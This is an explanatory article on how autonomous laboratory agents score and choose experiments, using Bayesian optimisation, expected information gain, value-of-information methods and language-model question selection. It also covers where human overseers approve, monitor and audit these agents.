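# How Autonomous Research Agents Should Choose Experiments Under Human Oversight

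## How an automated laboratory decides what to test next, and where people come in

In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses experiments, robots run them, and the results inform the next choice. In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, King (2026) counts Adam, which studied yeast genes in the 2000s, as the first machine to make new discoveries this way. Adam represented rival hypotheses in logic, chose experiments that could distinguish them, ran those experiments and revised the probability of each hypothesis. Its successor, Eve, screened compounds for drug discovery, which required efficient search more than explanation. Most self-driving laboratories descend from Eve. Agents that do purely computational research follow the same cycle, but their experiments run in code, such as simulations or the training of small models.

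Experiments use money, material and machine time, so the choice of the next one matters. It also matters to the overseer, the person or group who is responsible for what the agent does and can approve, redirect or stop it. Software that picks experiments faster than people can follow may discover more, but it may also spend a budget or run a risk for reasons nobody has examined.

### Once round the loop

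Lee, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Toward self-driving laboratory 2.0 for chemistry and materials discovery*, divide an automated laboratory into automated instruments, the AI that designs experiments, and the software that coordinates the two. They report that the most widely adopted method for designing experiments is Bayesian optimisation, which maintains a statistical model of how outcomes depend on settings and uses it to choose the next settings to try.

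*Self-driving laboratories to autonomously navigate the protein fitness landscape* (Rapp, Bremer and Romero, 2024) presents and tests SAMPLE, a protein-engineering system small enough to follow through a full cycle. The goal was to find a glycoside hydrolase, an enzyme that breaks down sugars, that would survive higher temperatures. The researchers supplied 34 pieces of DNA that could combine into 1,352 different enzymes. Each enzyme, paired with one standard test, is a design, meaning a candidate experiment with all its settings fixed.

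The loop starts with a surrogate model, a statistical model that predicts experimental outcomes and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. SAMPLE used a Gaussian process, which assumes that similar designs give similar results, and first fitted it to measurements of six natural enzymes. For an untested enzyme, the model predicts a value by combining the results so far, weighted by similarity, and estimates a spread around it. The spread is narrow for enzymes similar to those the robots have already measured and wide for dissimilar ones. A second model estimated the chance that an enzyme would work at all, since heat tolerance cannot be measured in an enzyme that is inactive.

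Next, an acquisition function, the formula that scores candidate experiments from the surrogate model's predictions, gave every untested enzyme a number. SAMPLE's rule, "Expected UCB" (for upper confidence bound), was in essence:

score = P(active) × (m − m_min + u)

Here m is the predicted heat tolerance, m_min is the lowest prediction for any candidate, and u is a margin for uncertainty taken from the model's 95% prediction interval. In an invented example, one enzyme has a prediction 10 degrees above the lowest, a margin of 2 and a 90% chance of being active, so it scores 0.9 × (10 + 2) = 10.8. A second has the same chance of being active, but its prediction is only 6 degrees above the lowest and its margin is 9, so it scores 0.9 × (6 + 9) = 13.5. The robots test the second enzyme first because its prediction is uncertain enough that it could turn out to be excellent. A third enzyme has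 the same prediction and margin as the second but only a 40% chance of being active, so it scores 6.0 and is left for later. In 10,000 simulated campaigns on older data from another enzyme family, the rule found heat-tolerant enzymes after 26 measurements on average. Choosing at random took three to four times as many, as did using the same score without the activity term.

SAMPLE tested three designs per round. To choose them, the software picked the design with the highest score, updated the model as if the result had matched the prediction, and then picked again. This made it less likely to choose three nearly identical designs. Robots then assembled the genes, made the proteins without living cells, heated them and measured the remaining activity, which took about nine hours from request to data point. Automatic checks looked for missing DNA, misshapen activity curves and signals no stronger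 than background. Designs that failed a check went back into the queue, and the other results were used to update the model for the next round.

Rapp and colleagues ran four copies of this agent for 20 rounds each. Every copy found enzymes at least 12 °C more heat-tolerant than the six it started from, while searching less than 2% of the candidates. Most had done so by round 11 or 12, when their predictions across all 1,352 enzymes still correlated only moderately, at about 0.5, with the best later estimate. The score rewarded finding heat-tolerant enzymes, and the agents did that without learning to predict heat tolerance accurately across the full set. *Optimized Machine Learning for Autonomous Enzymatic Reaction Intensification in a Self‐Driving Lab* describes an enzyme laboratory that tuned five reaction settings using a different score, expected improvement, which is the average amount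 by which a design should beat the best result so far. A laboratory that wants accurate predictions across all candidates can score designs by expected information gain, the average amount by which an experiment should reduce uncertainty about a chosen unknown.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

The spread around a prediction combines two kinds of uncertainty that an overseer has reason to distinguish. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, and more data can reduce it. If nobody has tested an enzyme with a particular combination of fragments, one test would remove much of this uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the outcome itself. SAMPLE's robots, for example, measured heat tolerance with an error of up to 1.6 °C. Repeating the measurement gives a more precise average but doesn't make the next single reading less variable. Only epistemic uncertainty is worth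 running more experiments to reduce, and an agent that cannot distinguish the two may keep returning to whichever experiment is noisiest.

Measurement noise also affects which experiments an agent chooses. SAMPLE's four agents ran the same software and started with the same six enzymes, but they picked different designs in the first round because small errors in measuring those enzymes had produced slightly different models. The differences then grew, and one agent reached heat-tolerant enzymes by round 7 while another needed 17 rounds. An overseer who asks why an agent ran a given experiment therefore needs the data and the model as they stood when the agent chose it, because running the same software again may well produce a different choice.

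### Four points at which people can act

People can set the goal and the limits, approve a proposed experiment before it runs, watch the run and interrupt it, and audit the results.

In SAMPLE, almost all the human influence came at the start. The researchers chose heat tolerance as the goal, built the test for it and fixed the set of DNA fragments, which ruled out every enzyme that those fragments could not form. Part of that work was wasted, because the best enzymes contained only natural fragments, and only two of the seven tested designs that included computer-designed fragments showed any activity. Although a scoring rule can help the system avoid bad candidates, it cannot add good ones that people left out. The founders of Ginkgo Bioworks, a Boston company with a robot-run laboratory, similarly say in NPR's *Scientists in 'autonomous laboratories' are starting to outsource work to robots*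 that people still have to provide the right questions and constraints.

How closely people can review experiments before approving them depends on how fast the agent proposes them. Three designs every nine hours would leave a biochemist ample time to read each one. *设计、实验、纠错全部自己来* (张, 2026), an article in a Chinese science newspaper, reports that people review the sequences and check the protocols of Google's wet-laboratory agent, which is still a research prototype. Ginkgo's work with OpenAI went much faster. The language model GPT-5 wrote recipes for making a protein outside living cells and cut the protein's cost by about 40%. Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology* reports more than 36,000 reactions in two months, while NPR reports more than 30,000 in six months. Even the slower rate is over 160 reactions a day. At that rate, people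 can approve a batch, or a rule for making batches, but can hardly approve each recipe.

People overseeing a run sometimes have to fix problems, even at night. *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* (Sisson, 2026) reports that at the A-Lab, a materials laboratory in Berkeley, a jammed rack or a spilled sample halts the robots and sends an alert to a sleeping graduate student, who logs in, looks through the cameras and tries to fix the problem. At Ginkgo, GPT-5 was given extra reagents and used so many that its recipe called for a negative volume of water, so technicians ran the experiment at a slightly larger total volume. That was sensible, but it changed the design, and unless the new volume is recorded, the next experiment will be chosen as if the original design had been run.

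Some loops run too fast for a person to intervene. *Benchmarking Autonomy in Scientific Experiments* (Le Houx, 2026) describes a crack that spreads at one micrometre per second, imaged at a resolution of 100 nanometres. The crack crosses one resolution step in 100 milliseconds, so with a tenfold safety factor the instrument has 10 milliseconds to read, interpret and move. People therefore have to put the limits into the software beforehand. Le Houx proposes that the system hand back control whenever the data fall outside the range in which its model is confident.

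Auditing catches what the other three miss. Rapp and colleagues remade each agent's best enzyme by ordinary laboratory methods. All four tolerated more heat than the best natural enzyme, two of them by nearly 10 °C. The gains were smaller than the robots had measured, which the researchers attributed to different test conditions. The A-Lab's audit took longer and came from outside researchers. Its 2023 paper in *Nature* reported dozens of new materials made autonomously within days, and received a correction after those researchers questioned whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims.

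### Legible and steerable

The value of these four points depends on whether the agent's choices are legible and whether the agent is steerable. A choice is legible when a qualified person can follow and check the real reasons for it in the time available. An agent is steerable when its later choices change as intended after a person intervenes.

An agent can be legible without being steerable, or the reverse. A scripted scan that measures a sample point by point in a fixed order is highly legible. Yet, as Le Houx observes, the script continues when the sample degrades or the beam fluctuates, and an operator who notices can do little except stop it and write another. A language model may be steerable but not legible. When told to leave out a reagent, it omits it from every later recipe, but gives no reason that a chemist could check for the recipes it does propose. Responding to new input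 is also not enough to make an agent steerable. GPT-5's recipes changed as soon as the team supplied new reagents, and the change led to the negative water.

The time available for review also matters. SAMPLE's score for each enzyme breaks down into three numbers, which a biochemist could compare quickly. If the system produced hundreds of designs a day, the biochemist could still understand the numbers but would not have time to review them all.

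### How far autonomy has come

Several published scales grade laboratories by how much they leave to people. King's covers science in general, while Le Houx's covers large shared facilities, such as neutron and X-ray sources, where visiting teams get two to four days on the instrument.

| Level | King | Le Houx |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Software does only the calculations and searches that people request | People operate the instrument and interpret the data |
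| 1 | Software does one bounded task; people interpret the result | A fixed script runs regardless of what happens to the sample |
| 2 | Software links several tasks; people select and approve repeatedly | Software adjusts to simple signals, such as focus |
| 3 | Software chooses and runs experiments within a question and a space that people define | Software seeks out features that the user has specified, within set operating limits |
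| 4 | Software forms subsidiary questions; people set goals, resources, ethical limits and review points | Software plans across many samples; people keep a veto |
| 5 | Software finds its own problems and pursues them without human intervention | Software forms hypotheses, tests them and revises its models without human intervention |

The same level number means different things on the two scales. Le Houx treats "self-driving laboratory" as another name for level 5 and cites the A-Lab as a demonstration of it. By King's definitions the A-Lab would sit around level 3, which better fits Sisson's account of people setting the direction of inquiry and repairing the robots at night. King also notes that a high level does not imply good science, since a level 3 system may make an important discovery and a level 5 system may produce trivial or wrong work. Le Houx considers level 5 an unacceptable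 operational risk for shared national facilities because of the consequences of a failure.

Most of the recent demonstrations belong near King's level 3. Aspuru-Guzik's *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026) describes an agent that submits chemical measurements and interprets them within campaign limits that people define. Industrial practice is less autonomous. A review summarised by The Medicine Maker puts most automation in bioprocessing, the growing of cells and microbes to make products, at levels 1 to 2 of a similar scale. Other projects are moving toward higher levels. Chalmers' *Från hypotes och experiment till nya upptäckter* (2026) reports that an updated Eve, equipped with language models, identifies biological questions about yeast, proposes experiments and evaluates the results. In Toronto, Bai, Zhao and colleagues, in *Self-Building Labs*, had software develop the robot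 skills and workflows for a quantum-dot synthesis in 96 wells, while researchers set the goals and approved the plans. At level 3, people fix the list of possible actions at the outset, but software that can build new laboratory capabilities, as in the Toronto project, can extend that list.

### More hypotheses than tests

The pressure to let AI choose experiments comes partly from its success elsewhere in research, where it has made producing ideas and analyses faster but has not done the same for bench work. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 scientists, who reported that AI saves them nearly seven hours a week, most of which goes back into research. In the survey, 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages such as physical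 experiments and data collection. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, adds that the scientists came from online panels, so heavy users of AI may be overrepresented and the figures may be too high.

*Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) contrasts biomedicine, where each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative, with mathematics, where a program can generate a great many candidates and verify them with very little effort. Zitnik would have scientists choose which experiments to pursue while AI keeps the record that links each result to its hypothesis. People would still make the decisions, but they have a growing number of possible experiments to sort through.

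A bad ranking does more harm when the queue is longer, and auditing gives little protection against it. Outside researchers could challenge the A-Lab's materials because there were materials to examine, but a design that scored low and never ran gives them nothing to check. In SAMPLE, many of the enzymes that finished at the top had ranked near the bottom in the early rounds. They stayed in contention because the software kept rescoring the untested candidates. A laboratory that used its early scores to clear the backlog permanently would have discarded them.

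## Scoring experiments by the information they are expected to give

SAMPLE's score suited a search for the best candidate. For a laboratory that wants to answer a question instead, the standard score is expected information gain (EIG). It goes back to Lindley's 1956 paper *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, which applied Claude Shannon's measure of uncertainty to experiments run to gain knowledge rather than to reach a decision.

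### Two ways of writing the same score

To compute EIG, someone first has to choose the target quantity, θ, which is the unknown that the experiment should give information about. The agent also needs a prior, p(θ), which gives the probability of each value of θ before the experiment, and a model of the experiment, p(y | θ, d), which gives the probability of each outcome y given design d and a value of θ. *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (Rainforth, Foster and colleagues, 2023) points out that θ can be almost anything the model can simulate alongside the outcome, such as a physical constant, the best setting of a machine or a future measurement.

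Shannon entropy, written H, measures how uncertain a set of probabilities is. For possibilities with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on,

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

and the unit is the bit. Two equally likely possibilities have 1 bit of entropy, and a certainty has none.

When an outcome arrives, Bayes' rule converts the prior into a posterior, p(θ | y, d), the updated probability of each value of θ. The information gained is the entropy of the prior minus the entropy of the posterior. Nobody knows y in advance, so the agent averages over the possible outcomes, weighting each by its predicted probability, p(y | d):

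EIG(d) = H[θ] − E_y H[θ | y, d]

where E_y stands for that average. This is the expected fall in entropy about the unknown.

Bayes' rule also gives another route to the same number. It implies that

p(θ | y, d) / p(θ) = p(y | θ, d) / p(y | d)

In words, a result raises the probability of a value of θ by the same factor as that value raises the probability of the result. EIG is the average logarithm of the ratio on the left, so it is also the average logarithm of the ratio on the right, which works out as

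EIG(d) = H[y | d] − E_θ H[y | θ, d]

Here H[y | d] is the agent's uncertainty about the outcome, and E_θ H[y | θ, d] is the uncertainty that would remain, on average over θ, if the agent knew θ. When θ covers everything unknown in the model, subtracting the second term from the first removes the aleatoric part of the uncertainty and leaves the epistemic part. *Efficient Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design for Expensive Computational Models* (2026) gives the intermediate steps.

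Suppose a catalyst keeps failing, and a chemist considers two causes equally likely, poisoning by an impurity and damage from heat. A test comes out positive with probability 0.9 if the cause is an impurity and 0.1 if it is heat. The chemist starts with 1 bit of uncertainty about the cause. A positive result makes the impurity 90% likely and a negative result makes heat 90% likely, so either result leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty, and the EIG is 0.53 bits. The formula based on outcomes gives the same value, because positive and negative results are equally likely overall, which gives 1 bit of uncertainty about the result, and knowing the cause would reduce that to 0.47 bits.

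Another test comes out positive half the time whichever explanation is true. Its result is as hard to predict as the impurity test's, with one bit of entropy. But knowing the cause would not help to predict it, so the formula subtracts the full bit and EIG is zero.

An agent that scored tests only by how unpredictable their outcomes were would rank these two equally. This shortcut is called maximum entropy sampling. *Optimal experimental design* (Huan, Jagalur and Marzouk, 2024) shows that it gives the same ranking as EIG when every design has the same amount of noise. When the noise varies, the shortcut is unreliable. *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues, 2011) describes demonstrations in which it kept returning to the noisiest regions.

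The score also depends on what the agent already believes. If the chemist were 90% sure of the impurity beforehand, the impurity test would have an EIG of only 0.21 bits. The test would also have an 18% chance of a negative result, which would return the chemist to even odds. A single informative result can leave an agent less sure, even though EIG, which averages over the possible outcomes, is never negative. An overseer should therefore not judge an experiment a poor choice only because the agent's confidence fell afterward.

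People choose θ, and their choice can completely change how experiments rank. Huan and colleagues give an example in which a substance spreads from an unknown point in a square and drifts toward the top right corner, and the agent can place one sensor. The best positions for locating the source are about a fifth of the square's width from its centre. The best positions for predicting the later concentration at a particular spot are markedly different, and they depend on the spot. The model and prior are the same in every case. An overseer who asks for "the most informative experiment" therefore also needs to specify θ.

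### Why EIG is expensive to compute

Listing every possibility works for two explanations and two results, but most scientific models have continuous unknowns and outcomes. The overall probability of an outcome, p(y | d), is then hard to compute, because the agent must average p(y | θ, d) over every value of θ and repeat this for each outcome it simulates. The score also uses the logarithm of p(y | d). An estimate of p(y | d) from random samples may be right on average, but its logarithm will be too low on average, because the logarithm falls further for an underestimate than it rises for an equal overestimate.

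Nested Monte Carlo accepts this error and tries to shrink it. The agent simulates N experiments, each with its own θₙ and outcome yₙ. For each of them it draws M further values of θ from the prior, written θ′ₘ, and uses their average to approximate p(y | d):

EIG(d) ≈ (1/N) Σₙ log₂ [ p(yₙ | θₙ, d) / ( (1/M) Σₘ p(yₙ | θ′ₘ, d) ) ]

For the chemist's impurity test, whose true EIG is 0.53 bits, this formula gives an average of 1.27 bits when M is 1, which is more than the total uncertainty there was to remove. When M is 10, it gives 0.58 bits. For the uninformative test, it gives exactly zero at any M. Because the error differs between designs, a small M can put experiments in the wrong order. A large M requires more computation, since the agent has to evaluate the model about N × M times. At the best rate that Rainforth and colleagues give for this method, cutting the typical error tenfold takes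 about 1,000 times as much computation, compared with 100 times for ordinary Monte Carlo. They also describe a scheme that combines estimates at several values of M to remove the bias and recover the ordinary rate, though each sample can still require a lot of computation.

Experiments with few possible outcomes, such as "active" or "inactive", allow a cheaper method. The agent draws one set of N values of θ and uses it for every outcome. Writing p̂(y) for the average of p(y | θₙ, d) over that set, the finite-outcome estimator is

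EIG(d) ≈ Σ_y [ (1/N) Σₙ p(y | θₙ, d) log₂ p(y | θₙ, d) − p̂(y) log₂ p̂(y) ]

No fresh inner samples are necessary, because the agent can compute p̂(y) once for each outcome and reuse it.

When outcomes are continuous, variational methods replace the term that is hard to compute with an approximation learned from simulated data. Learning the approximation and averaging are separate steps, so their computing times add instead of multiplying. An approximation to p(y | d) gives an upper bound on EIG, and an approximation to the posterior gives a lower bound. A search for the best design should maximise a lower bound, because maximising an upper bound would favour designs for which the approximation is poor.

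Having both bounds also helps a reviewer. If the lower bound for the agent's preferred design is above the upper bound for the runner-up, the preference follows from the model. If the ranges overlap, the preference may be due to estimation error, and a reviewer who favours the runner-up for other reasons may lose very little expected information by choosing it.

### Planning more than one experiment ahead

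Even an exact EIG measures only the information expected from the next experiment. An agent that always runs the highest-scoring design is greedy, or myopic, because it ignores how one experiment can make later ones more useful. *Deep Adaptive Design* (Foster, Ivanova and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with the problem of cutting a line twice so that the pieces are as even as possible. A greedy cutter starts in the middle and then has to cut one of the halves, which leaves a half and two quarters. Someone who planned both cuts would make them at one third and two thirds.

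Planning several experiments ahead is hard because the number of possible sequences of designs and outcomes grows very quickly. Houlsby and colleagues therefore choose each experiment greedily, and cite theoretical work showing that greedy choices can come close to the best possible. How much an agent loses by being greedy depends on the problem.

Deep Adaptive Design avoids planning during the experiment by training an amortised policy, a model that outputs the next experiment directly without computing scores at the time of choice. Training takes place entirely in simulation. The software draws a "true" value θ₀ from the prior. A neural network proposes a design, the simulator returns an outcome, and the network receives the growing history of designs and outcomes and proposes again, until it reaches the planned number of experiments, T. The software then scores the complete history h by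 how much better θ₀ explains it than L other values drawn from the prior do:

score = log [ p(h | θ₀) / average of p(h | θ) over θ₀ and the L other values ]

It adjusts the network to raise this score and starts again with a new θ₀. The average score is a lower bound on the total EIG of the sequence and gets closer to the true value as L grows.

This works because the information gains of successive experiments add up. The entropy after the first experiment is the starting entropy for the second, so the intermediate terms cancel and only the initial and final entropies remain. The network can therefore learn to choose a less informative first experiment when it leads to better ones later, and training never requires computing a posterior.

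Foster and colleagues tested the method on a search for two hidden sources, with 30 measurements of the combined signal. The trained network's measurements spiralled outward until one picked up a strong signal, and then clustered around it. The network chose all 30 measurements in 0.05 seconds, while a conventional method that updated the posterior and maximised EIG at each step took about two and a half hours. The network's total EIG was between 10.9 and 12.4, against 8.8 to 9.1 for the conventional method.

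That gap probably reflects errors in the conventional method more than the value of planning. A fixed list of 30 positions, chosen before any measurement, scored 8.8 to 8.9, so the conventional method gained almost nothing from seeing its results. Foster and colleagues suggest poor approximation of the posterior as one cause. They also ran a cleaner test, simple enough that the greedy choice can be computed exactly, with two measurements and a single source on a line, probably near zero. The greedy agent measures first at 0 and is then equally likely to measure on either side. The network measures first at about −0.4 and then to the right of that point, and it gains more information in total.

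The network's advantage was smaller on other tasks. In timing four observations of a spreading infection, its total EIG was 2.11, against 2.08 for the conventional method and 2.02 for a fixed plan, and its margin over the conventional method was about the size of the statistical error. In a psychology task that asks people to choose between money now and £100 later, the network beat a specialised adaptive method by about 5.0 to 4.5 over 20 questions. The network chose all 20 questions in 0.09 seconds, while the specialised method took 25 seconds, a delay that a participant would notice.

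The original method needs an explicit formula for the probability of each outcome, experiments that are independent once θ is known, and designs that vary continuously. *Implicit Deep Adaptive Design* (Ivanova, Foster and colleagues, 2021) removed the first two requirements. It can use a simulator instead of a formula if the simulator is differentiable, meaning that software can compute how small changes in its inputs affect its output. *Step-DAD* (2025) updates the policy at intervals during the experiment, which adapts it to the data collected so far but brings back some of the computation. *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) applies the approach to language models.

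These gains in speed make oversight harder. An agent that computes EIG for every candidate leaves a ranked list, so a reviewer can see which designs the chosen one beat and by how much. An amortised policy returns one design without any scores. The reviewer could calculate that design's EIG afterwards, but the check is misleading in the cases where planning helps. In the single-source test, a first measurement at −0.4 has a lower EIG than one at 0, so a good choice would look like a mistake. Redirecting the agent also takes longer, because the network is trained for a particular prior, model and target quantity, and an overseer who wants to change one of them generally has to retrain the network.

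### Choosing which examples to label

Active learning is the branch of machine learning in which software chooses the data it will learn from, usually by selecting examples for people or instruments to label. A design is then an input x, and its outcome is the label y. Houlsby and colleagues score each input by

BALD(x) = H[y | x, D] − E_θ H[y | x, θ]

where D is the data so far, θ stands for the parameters of the model, and the average runs over the values of θ that remain plausible given D. This is EIG in its outcome form, with the model's own parameters as the target quantity. The name stands for Bayesian active learning by disagreement. The score is high when the model as a whole is unsure of the label but each plausible version of it is confident, which can only happen if those versions disagree. The chemist's impurity test fits that description. With the uninformative test, both explanations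 predict a coin flip, so there is no disagreement to resolve.

The outcome form also takes much less computation. Suppose an agent wanted to learn which of SAMPLE's 1,352 candidate enzymes are active. To calculate the fall in entropy about the parameters directly, it would have to update its model for both possible results of every test, 2,704 times in all, before choosing one experiment. BALD, which uses the outcome form, needs only the current model and its predictions.

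BALD counts information about every parameter, including those that affect no prediction anyone needs, so it can give irrelevant inputs high scores. Houlsby and colleagues offer a partial remedy, in which people divide the parameters into those of interest and "nuisance" parameters, and the score counts only information about the parameters of interest.

### Searching for the best design

Bayesian optimisation instead aims to find the design with the best outcome. Frazier (2018), in *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization*, describes it as a method for problems in which each evaluation takes minutes or hours, and says it works best with fewer than 20 continuous settings. In the formulas below, μ is the surrogate model's prediction for a design and σ is the standard deviation expressing the model's epistemic uncertainty.

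Expected improvement compares a design with the best result so far, f*. When the predictions follow a normal distribution, as they do with a Gaussian process, *Bayesian Approach for Radial Kernel Parameter Tuning* (2023) gives it as

EI(d) = (μ − f*) Φ(Z) + σ φ(Z), with Z = (μ − f*) / σ

Φ(Z) is the probability that the design beats f*, and φ(Z) is the height of the standard bell curve at Z. The first term rewards a good prediction and the second rewards uncertainty. If σ is zero, the score is zero.

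The upper confidence bound is simpler:

UCB(d) = μ + √β σ

The number √β sets how many standard deviations the score adds for uncertainty. *Bayesian Optimization on the Equilibrium Manifold* (2026) explains that choosing β means choosing how confident the agent should be that the true value lies below the bound. SAMPLE's rule multiplied a version of this score by the probability that the enzyme would work.

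EIG also has a short formula for a Gaussian process. *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting* (2009) gives the general version, which for a single measurement reduces to ½ log₂(1 + σ²/n²), where σ is the standard deviation of the prediction and n is that of the measurement noise. When σ equals n, the measurement is expected to give half a bit of information. The prediction μ does not appear in the formula, so a design does not score higher for being promising.

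The table applies these scores to three hypothetical enzymes. The best enzyme so far in the campaign tolerates 60 °C, and the measurements have noise of 1.6 °C. The table includes the probability of improvement, which is Φ(Z) alone.

| Enzyme | μ (°C) | σ (°C) | Probability of improvement | Expected improvement (°C) | UCB with √β = 1 (°C) | EIG (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 61 | 1 | 84% | 1.08 | 62 | 0.24 |
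| B | 58 | 6 | 37% | 1.53 | 64 | 1.96 |
| C | 40 | 8 | 0.6% | 0.02 | 48 | 2.35 |

A has the highest probability of improvement, since it will probably beat the record by a degree or so. B has the highest expected improvement and UCB, since it could beat the record by a wide margin, though it will probably fall short. C is almost certainly a poor enzyme, but it has the highest EIG because the model's predictions are most uncertain for it. All three choices are reasonable for some purpose, but an overseer who thought the campaign's goal was to find the best enzyme would be right to question C.

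UCB also lets people easily adjust the balance by changing √β. It ranks A above B when √β is below 0.6. People can predict how changing this one number will shift the choice of the next experiment, which helps make the agent steerable.

A single score can also combine information and optimisation. Entropy search, as *Efficient computation of the Knowledge Gradient for Bayesian Optimization* (2022) describes it, calculates the EIG about which design is best. Enzyme C would score low unless it resembled better candidates, because learning its exact heat tolerance would otherwise reveal little about which enzyme is best. The same paper also covers the knowledge gradient, which scores a design by how much a test of it should raise the model's highest prediction for any design. This addresses a weakness in expected improvement, which treats the best result so far as accurate even though noise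 may have inflated it. According to *Bayesian optimization for materials design* (2015), the knowledge gradient and expected improvement are identical when measurements have no noise and the final choice must be a design already tested. *Pragmatic Curiosity* (2026) proposes a single framework for seeking both information and good outcomes.

### What the information is worth

The knowledge gradient already measures something other than information, namely how much better the final choice should be. Decision theory has a general version of this idea, the expected value of sample information (EVSI). Jackson, Johnson and colleagues (2021), in *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research*, define it as the expected benefit from collecting a specific set of data. For a choice among actions a,

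EVSI(d) = E_y [ max_a E(payoff of a | y, d) ] − max_a E(payoff of a)

The agent works out the payoff of the best action after each possible result, averages these payoffs over the results, and subtracts the payoff of the best action available now.

Suppose the plant in the catalyst example could buy a purifier, which would gain it $100,000 if an impurity is to blame and lose it $50,000 if heat is. Without further evidence, the odds are even and buying has an expected payoff of $25,000, so the plant should buy. If the chemist runs the impurity test first, a positive result raises the expected payoff of buying to $85,000. A negative result turns it into an expected loss of $35,000, so the plant would not buy and its payoff would be $0. The two results are equally likely, so the expected payoff with the test is $42,500, and the test is worth the $17,500 difference.

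If the purifier were cheap enough that the plant would lose only $10,000 in the case of heat damage, buying it would have an expected payoff of $1,000 even after a negative result. The plant would buy it regardless of the result, so EVSI would be zero even though the test would still provide 0.53 bits. An agent that maximised EIG would treat the two situations as identical and run the test in both.

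There are still good reasons to use EIG. Houlsby and colleagues note that people may not know in advance what decisions they will use the data for, or may want to use one dataset for several. Payoffs are also hard to state for basic research. But using EIG still involves a value judgement. Huan and colleagues recount a 1979 argument by the statistician José Bernardo, who treated reporting a probability distribution for θ as the decision, and the logarithm of the probability it gave to the true value as the payoff. The value of an experiment is then exactly its EIG. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) starts from the same idea to build a version of EIG that is less sensitive to errors in the model. An agent that uses EIG therefore values every bit of information about θ equally, whether or not anyone will use it.

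EVSI also gives a reason to stop experimenting. Jackson and colleagues subtract the cost of a study from its EVSI and recommend the study size with the largest difference. For the more expensive purifier, a $20,000 version of the impurity test would not be worth running by this standard. *A Pragmatic Bayesian Adaptive Trial Design Based on the Value of Information* adds a shortcut for clinical trials, which is to calculate the value of perfect knowledge. This calculation is much easier, and if even perfect knowledge would not justify continuing the trial, no real data can. At the plant, knowing the cause for certain would be worth $25,000, so the chemist can reject any test that costs more without working out how informative it is.

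### Costs, harms and the overseer's time

None of these scores includes the cost of an experiment, except EVSI when a study's cost is subtracted from it. *On the Measure of the Information in a Statistical Experiment* (Ginebra, 2007) opens by "setting aside experimental costs", as is usual. A laboratory can roughly correct for cost or duration by dividing EIG by it. Per hour, a test that provides 0.5 bits in an hour ranks above one that provides 0.9 bits in a day. *A value of information framework for assessing the trade-offs associated with uncertainty* accounts for both the cost and the duration of chemical toxicity tests. Duration matters because people may remain exposed to a chemical while they wait for the result.

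Harm is harder to correct for. Two designs that give the same outcomes with the same probabilities have the same EIG, even if only one vents a toxic gas. Expected improvement and UCB also ignore harm unless people include it in the outcome they optimise. Basic EVSI counts the consequences of the decision made after the experiment, but not what happens while the experiment runs. People can add a penalty for harm to any of these scores, but a large enough gain in information will outweigh it. If no gain should justify the harm, people have to remove the design from the candidates before scoring.

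None of the formulas include the overseer's time, though it may be the scarcest resource in the laboratory. An amortised policy can propose a design in milliseconds, while a chemist may need ten minutes to check it. At that rate a reviewer can check fewer than 50 designs in an eight-hour day, so it makes sense to score experiments by expected information per hour of review rather than per hour of robot time. Ranking by that measure would tend to favour fewer and larger experiments, and designs similar to ones the reviewer has already checked. The laboratory could also estimate part of the information it gives up through oversight by comparing what it expects to learn from the reviewed experiments with what the robots could have gathered unreviewed in the same day.

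## Language models as the choosers of experiments

To compute EIG, an agent needs a prior and a model of how outcomes depend on the unknown. A Gaussian process can supply predictions when designs have a fixed form and results are numbers. It can't help a biologist find out why a cell culture died, because the possible explanations and tests exist only as sentences. A language model can propose both, and can estimate how likely each result would be under each explanation. Asking the model directly for the best next experiment is easier, but produces no score to check. *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) also notes that models prompted this way struggle to adapt their questions to earlier answers.

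Much of the testing uses Twenty Questions, a game in which the player has 20 questions to identify a hidden target, such as an animal. The target is θ, each question is a design and each answer is an outcome. A perfectly chosen yes-or-no question provides 1 bit, so 20 of them could identify one target among about a million. The game tests information gathering in isolation, but it leaves out the expense and risk of harm that many experiments involve.

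### Scoring questions with the model's own predictions

BED-LLM computes EIG at the moment of choice, using an ordinary language model with no extra training. Each turn has five steps:

1. The language model proposes a varied batch of hypotheses. The software has the model check each one against every earlier answer, discards any that make an observed answer too unlikely, removes duplicates and gives the rest equal probability.
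2. The model proposes candidate questions, with or without seeing the list of hypotheses.
3. For each question, the model predicts the probability of each answer under each hypothesis, and the software calculates EIG with the finite-outcome estimator.
4. The software asks the question with the highest EIG.
5. It adds the answer to the history and keeps the hypotheses that still fit.

Choudhury and colleagues illustrate this with a hidden person who is known to be male and born in the 20th century. The answer to "Is this person European?" has 0.97 bits of uncertainty, which would fall to 0.17 if the agent knew who the person was, so the EIG is 0.80 bits. Whether the person prefers thrash metal to death metal is nearly as uncertain, at 0.89 bits, but the EIG is only 0.01 bits because knowing who the person was would barely help the agent predict the answer. The chemist's uninformative test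 scored zero for the same reason.

Step 1 includes checks because the model's unfiltered beliefs are unreliable. Choudhury and colleagues found that language models concentrate on a few hypotheses, and that even GPT-4o often proposed ones that contradicted earlier answers, especially as the history grew. A language model's joint probabilities also depend on whether the software asks for the hypothesis or the answer first. The two formulas for EIG, which always agree for a proper statistical model, can therefore give different scores. BED-LLM normally starts with hypotheses because answers are simpler to predict.

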